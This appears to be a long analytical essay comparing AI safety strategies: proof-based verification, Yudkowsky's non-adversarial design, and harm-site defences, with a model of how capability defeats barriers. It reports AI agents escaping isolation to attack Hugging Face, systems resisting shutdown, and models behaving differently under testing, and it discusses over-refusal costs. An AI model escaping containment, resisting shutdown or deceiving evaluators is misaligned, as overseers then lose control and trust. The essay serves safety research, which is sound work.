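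Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is an AI. People harmed by a violation can sue.

A referral is easy to make and to check, but the Raine case suggests that it may achieve little alone. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If so, each of these would have counted as a success under a rule that required only referrals, while the conversations continued. A company that had to monitor long conversations and act on what it found might have noticed that the referrals were not working. This supports Coglianese and Crum's view that specific rules should supplement continuous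 management instead of replacing it.

Continuous management also has a weakness, since it depends on people to keep control. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff received an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. Better procedures might have helped, but so might a fixed rule that nobody may run such a test until someone has confirmed that the agents can't reach the internet. Regulators could reasonably impose such rules where a dangerous action is easy to name and a check is easy to verify. For harms that depend on a conversation's meaning, they will probably have to rely more on continuous management and on auditors who examine its results as well as its paperwork.

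## The case for safety through the design itself

The law can require a company to protect people without settling where the main protection should be. Some computer scientists want developers to prove that an AI system is safe before it can act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that if a system is looking for a way past its guardrails, its design has already failed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think that making models safe offers only limited protection, and would strengthen defenses where harm occurs, such as in email systems.

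### Proving that a system is safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, begin with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. They want stronger evidence, which has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
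- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks the system against the specification, using the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the chance of failure.

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The water is at 95 metres and will spill over the top at 100. The system proposes keeping the gates shut for six hours to save water for the power station. According to the world model, rain can raise the water by at most half a metre an hour, and opening the gates will always stop the rise. The specification requires the water to stay below 100 metres. The verifier can approve the plan, because the water cannot rise above 98 metres before the gates open.

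If a storm raises the water by a metre an hour, the water will reach the top after five hours, even though the proof contains no mistake. The verifier would also approve a plan to open every gate at once, even if the flood would sweep away people camping downstream, because the specification covers only the reservoir. A proof therefore guarantees safety only if the world model is accurate and the specification includes everything that matters.

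Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for errors in the world model. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most *ε*, a plan proved safe for *n* steps has at least a (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of meeting its specification. With a one in 10,000 chance of error each hour, this lower bound is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. This is a good reason to approve a system for short periods and check it again, as they also suggest.

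A developer can write a conservative specification that rules out some harmless outcomes along with the harmful ones, rather than one that describes everything people want. The dam's owner could forbid any level above 98 metres and any release the river can't carry, without deciding how to balance electricity, farming and fishing. A system can satisfy such limits completely and then gain nothing by going further, whereas an agent that maximises an incomplete goal keeps pursuing it and may sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out.

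Even a conservative specification is hard to write for a chatbot. A rule against harmful advice needs a definition of harm and a model of what people will do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a range of human behaviour instead of trying to predict it. But if that range includes someone who would misuse any fact about chemistry, the verifier would have to block every answer that contains one.

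Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which gives this approach an important advantage. A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof. Ball and colleagues showed that a filter with less computing time than the model it guards may be unable to recognise a harmful request. A proof checker avoids this difficulty because the more powerful system must supply the proof, and the checker can block any action that comes without one.

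Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that only proof could guarantee control of an AI system more capable than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In their example, terrorists try to use AI to design and spread a virus, but chips would not run programs that lacked a proof of safety, DNA machines would not make unproven sequences, and the drones would not fly. They expect most of the deployed programs not to be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify. Instead, AI would help discover useful methods and rewrite them as ordinary software with proofs attached.

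*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that "provably safe" general AI was feasible. He thought a proof about a system's long-term goals would work only for an imaginary design that needed an impossible amount of computing. He also warned that a proof based on current physics might lose relevance when physicists revised their theories.

New physics is probably a smaller problem for safety proofs than facts the proofs leave out. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories of physics are accurate in the conditions where computers operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. But attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a new molecule is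 poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

Goertzel's doubt about feasibility is more serious for a general-purpose system than for a narrow one. With enormous effort, people have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct. Proving that a DNA machine cannot make certain listed pathogens is a much more modest goal than proving that it makes only safe molecules.

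AI has made proofs easier to find. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in one collection in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. In 2025 the company Harmonic reported that its system had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs that a computer could check. Developers have also begun to formally verify code written by AI.

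This progress mainly improves the verifier. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, and a better theorem prover would not reveal that anyone was camping below the dam. AI could find cases where two draft specifications give different answers, but people would still have to choose between them.

### Building a system that does not look for a way out

Under Yudkowsky's *Non-Adversarial Principle*, an AI system's design should never bring it into conflict with its operators. If the system has an off-switch, its builders should first ask how to give it goals that favor having the switch, and only then how to defend the switch. If the system isn't ready to use the internet, they should try to build it so that it wouldn't try to go online.

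Yudkowsky treats an AI system as a search through possible actions. Builders who lock a system in rely on that search finding no way out. But they can block only the routes they think of, and a capable system may consider others. For example, it might send mobile phone signals by controlling how its computer uses memory. Yudkowsky concludes that the search for an escape should never run.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, explains why very rare flaws can matter. A program that accepts one kilobyte of data has about 10<sup>2400</sup> possible inputs. Suppose 10<sup>100</sup> of them make it misbehave. A computer trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understood the program might.

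The dialogue recommends removing assumptions from a design instead of adding obstacles. A cautious programmer might encrypt a file of passwords and hide the key elsewhere. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. A better design stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can practically reverse. The computer can check a password against the hash, but someone who steals the file doesn't have the passwords.

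This is inherently safe design. The password example also shows why extra layers may add little security. Someone who can read the whole disk can probably find all seven keys, even if they are hidden in different places.

Yudkowsky still accepts barriers as a fallback. He would keep an AI system under development off the internet, just as a nuclear plant has a containment building. But nobody runs a nuclear plant expecting its core to melt, and he thinks people likewise shouldn't run an AI system they expect to try to escape.

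The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to build such a system. Nearly any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. If its developers block one way of resisting, it may find a similar one they haven't blocked. Yudkowsky himself calls this a major open problem. Developers who thought they had solved it would also struggle to confirm that they had, because a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

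In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' isolation failed because of flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about, the kind of failure Yudkowsky warned of. OpenAI's plan to reward models for reporting a broken task fits his principle well. But the company has no proof that this training will work, so for now it also needs much better isolation.

How much a developer should worry about rare flaws depends partly on how much damage they can do. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, had seen large companies manage with poor protection against fraud. Their losses were a tiny share of their costs, and they saw little chance of those losses growing a hundredfold. That approach is sensible for ordinary fraud, but not for a system that could do unlimited damage or whose ability to attack could rise suddenly. In the sequel, Yudkowsky also demands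 less of simple internet systems, whose builders can use well-tested software, than of systems so new that nobody has worked out good practice.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has long argued that safety is part of building something well. Civil engineers treat staying up as a basic requirement of any bridge. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade, which adding railings could not have done.

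Structural theory corrected builders' errors, but well-built bridges still have railings because drivers make mistakes. Chatbot makers need a similar theory, which doesn't exist yet, and they also have to deal with users who make mistakes or act maliciously.

### Protection where the harm would occur

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* is mainly about malicious users. Their clearest example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email might say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model doesn't have access to, so the model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write ordinary emails.

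Disinformation raises a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarise true stories for someone who wanted to mislead people.

Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where attackers use a model's output. Email providers already scan messages and block known dangerous websites, and these defences work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Suppliers can screen orders for DNA and other materials to guard against biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions. For example, developers should train models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

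A developer could try to solve the problem by giving the model more information about each user. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology*, their longer 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that this would require access to a lot of personal data. It would violate the principle of least privilege and create a new target for data theft.

Limits on models can also hurt defenders. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself during the July attack, and had to use Chinese models. The US government had allowed the American models to be released only with limits on their cybersecurity abilities.

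Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their case in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which argues for making society more resilient before restricting what companies can release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* moved partly in this direction by making societal resilience a fourth main research area, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. But it kept the three existing areas, which include building safer models.

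In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This seems right, because later defences vary greatly in quality. If an email filter misses one phishing message in a hundred, most of the damage may be stolen accounts that people can recover, but if DNA suppliers miss one order for a dangerous virus, the result could be a pandemic. A model that refuses to help design the virus is therefore worth having, even if some attackers get past it.

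Defences outside the model also burden people who did not choose to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and give the example that everyone now has to question whether a realistic video is genuine. They think developers should bear some of this burden but see no legal tool that would make them.

They recognise that their argument about missing context is weaker for accidents. The gym's booking service had the information needed to stop the agent, so its operators could have built in a control instead of leaving the problem to society.

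### How different the approaches are

In practice, each approach keeps the others' protections in a supporting role.

| Main protection | What it keeps as a supplement | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that actions meet a specification | A monitor and a backup system | The world model or the specification may be wrong |
| A system that does not seek a way out | Isolation and other barriers | Nobody knows how to build it or confirm that it works |
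| Defences where harm would occur | Refusals by the model and monitoring of accounts | Some harms have no good later defence |

Even the proof-based approach uses a guardrail while the system is running. In one version, no output takes effect until the verifier approves it. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong. At the dam, the monitor could open the gates as soon as the water rose by more than half a metre in an hour. They also want a backup system, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. The monitor and backup together are very close to the Simplex architecture.

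An ordinary guardrail also contains simple versions of the three parts of a proof-based system. When the online shop's payment service rejects refunds above $50, the cap is a conservative specification and the payment service is the verifier. The world model is just the assumption that all refunds go through that service. If the assistant can also send gift cards, that assumption is wrong and the cap fails, even if the payment service works correctly.

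Proofs therefore tend to succeed and fail in the same cases as plain guardrails. They suit actions that someone can define precisely, but not harm that depends on what advice means to a particular person.

Supporters of these approaches still disagree about which protection to rely on most. Much of that disagreement comes from different expectations about how capable AI systems will become.

### Whether greater ability defeats guardrails

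A system gets past a barrier only if the barrier has a flaw and the system finds it:

**chance of getting past = chance that a usable flaw exists × chance that the system finds it**

Greater ability raises the second factor. Suppose the barriers are independent and each has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that a system could use.

| Chance that the system finds an existing flaw | Gets past one barrier | Gets past two barriers |
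|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| 50% | 1 in 40 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 |

In this example, greater ability makes one barrier a hundred times less reliable and two barriers ten thousand times less reliable. But the chance of getting past one barrier never exceeds 5%, because even a perfect attacker cannot use a flaw that doesn't exist. MIRI's dialogue also argues that an attacker's cleverness doesn't matter if the program has no way of misbehaving.

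If a system is much less able than people at the relevant task, guardrails can provide most of the safety. People can predict what the system might try and hire testers who are better than it is at attacking the guardrails.

A system about as able as a skilled person will find some flaws that its developers missed, as OpenAI's agents did. The developers can still test a barrier against attackers of similar skill and use their own AI systems to look for flaws first. But the system's own tendencies matter much more at this stage, because a barrier will sometimes fail, and the system may then do whatever it was trying to do.

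The 5% estimate becomes doubtful for a system far more capable than any person, because people would have based it on attacks they could imagine or carry out, and the system might use others. Two barriers may also share a weakness that nobody has noticed. The most reliable protections would be ones that don't depend on outsmarting the system, such as proofs about narrow limits, or leaving out a dangerous connection. If developers had neither these protections nor good evidence that the system wouldn't seek a way out, the safest choice would be not to run it.

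These levels apply to particular tasks, because the same system can be better than most experts at finding software flaws but worse than a careful clerk at noticing a suspicious invoice. A developer should therefore compare the system's ability with the specific barrier it might attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether AI will ever have such an advantage. They expect its capabilities to keep increasing, but in most tasks they expect no large gap between AI and people who use AI tools. They also think society can control how much power AI systems get. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal. Its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

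This describes well how careful organisations adopt a new product, but it is less reassuring about systems that can take access for themselves. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's machines even though nobody had decided to trust them with that access. A system that behaves well only until it has enough power would also pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help. But the Singapore Consensus warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to check whether this oversight works.

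Persuasion is also in dispute, because many barriers include a person who could be persuaded to remove them. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not become meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argued that tests in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity were weak evidence on this, since people often give to charity willingly. If their prediction is wrong, human approval will become a weaker protection as systems improve, but a payment limit that nobody on duty can raise would still hold.

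### Whether guardrails take effort away from design

Yudkowsky worries that once a system has a barrier, its builders will think failures inside it no longer matter. The Therac-25 gives this worry some support, since AECL reused software whose faults the older machine's interlocks had hidden.

A guardrail can also make it less profitable to improve a design. In the earlier example of a product used a million times, a better design saved $9 million by itself, but only $900,000 alongside a guardrail that failed one time in ten. If the better design cost an extra $2 million, a company with the guardrail would sensibly keep the old design.

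That decision would become a mistake if a more capable version of the product got past the guardrail half the time. The better design would then save $4.5 million, well above its $2 million cost. Design research can take years, so a company that waited for its guardrails to weaken might start too late. The company should therefore base its design spending on the failure rate it expects with future systems, not the rate it measures today.

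Removing the guardrail would be a poor way to restore the incentive, because users would suffer more accidents in the meantime. A guardrail can also help designers if the company records blocked actions, since each one may point to a fault in the system.

Conversely, a company that hopes to prove its system safe in a few years may neglect simple limits that would prevent accidents now. The Singapore Consensus found that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so preventing those did not require more research on design or guardrails. It called for stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use the methods they have. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to fund cheap tests alongside more ambitious work on proof, partly because nobody knows how soon more dangerous systems will arrive.
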